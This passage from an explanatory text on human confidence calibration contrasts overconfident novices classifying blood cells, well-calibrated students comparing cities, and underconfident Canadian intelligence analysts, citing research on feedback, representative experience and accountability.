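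The blood-cell novices could have been calibrated without becoming experts, which would have taken far more than 100 pictures. On average, each gave almost 50 extreme answers in the first 100. Judging by their average calibration curve, perhaps 10 to 17 of those were wrong, when a calibrated person would have expected five or fewer. They had enough evidence to realise that they should be less sure, even if they couldn't yet tell which cells were cancerous. Apparently most didn't keep count of their mistakes, or didn't act on the count.

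Martin and Mandel found that keeping count for people doesn't always solve the problem either. The theories cover what information people need, but not how to get them to use it.

The students who judged random pairs of cities are the opposite exception, since they did well on average without feedback. If Gigerenzer and colleagues are correct, good calibration in such cases depends on whether people's earlier experience was representative, and may not require feedback on the judgements themselves. Infants and apes, who can see what is in the box, may need even less experience.

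The Canadian analysts are a different kind of exception because they were underconfident. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time, and most of the theories aim to explain such overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because others would hold them to account. If so, better learning might not have corrected their numbers. The incentives for honesty that Kadane and Fischhoff recommend are the only condition discussed here that deals directly with that problem.
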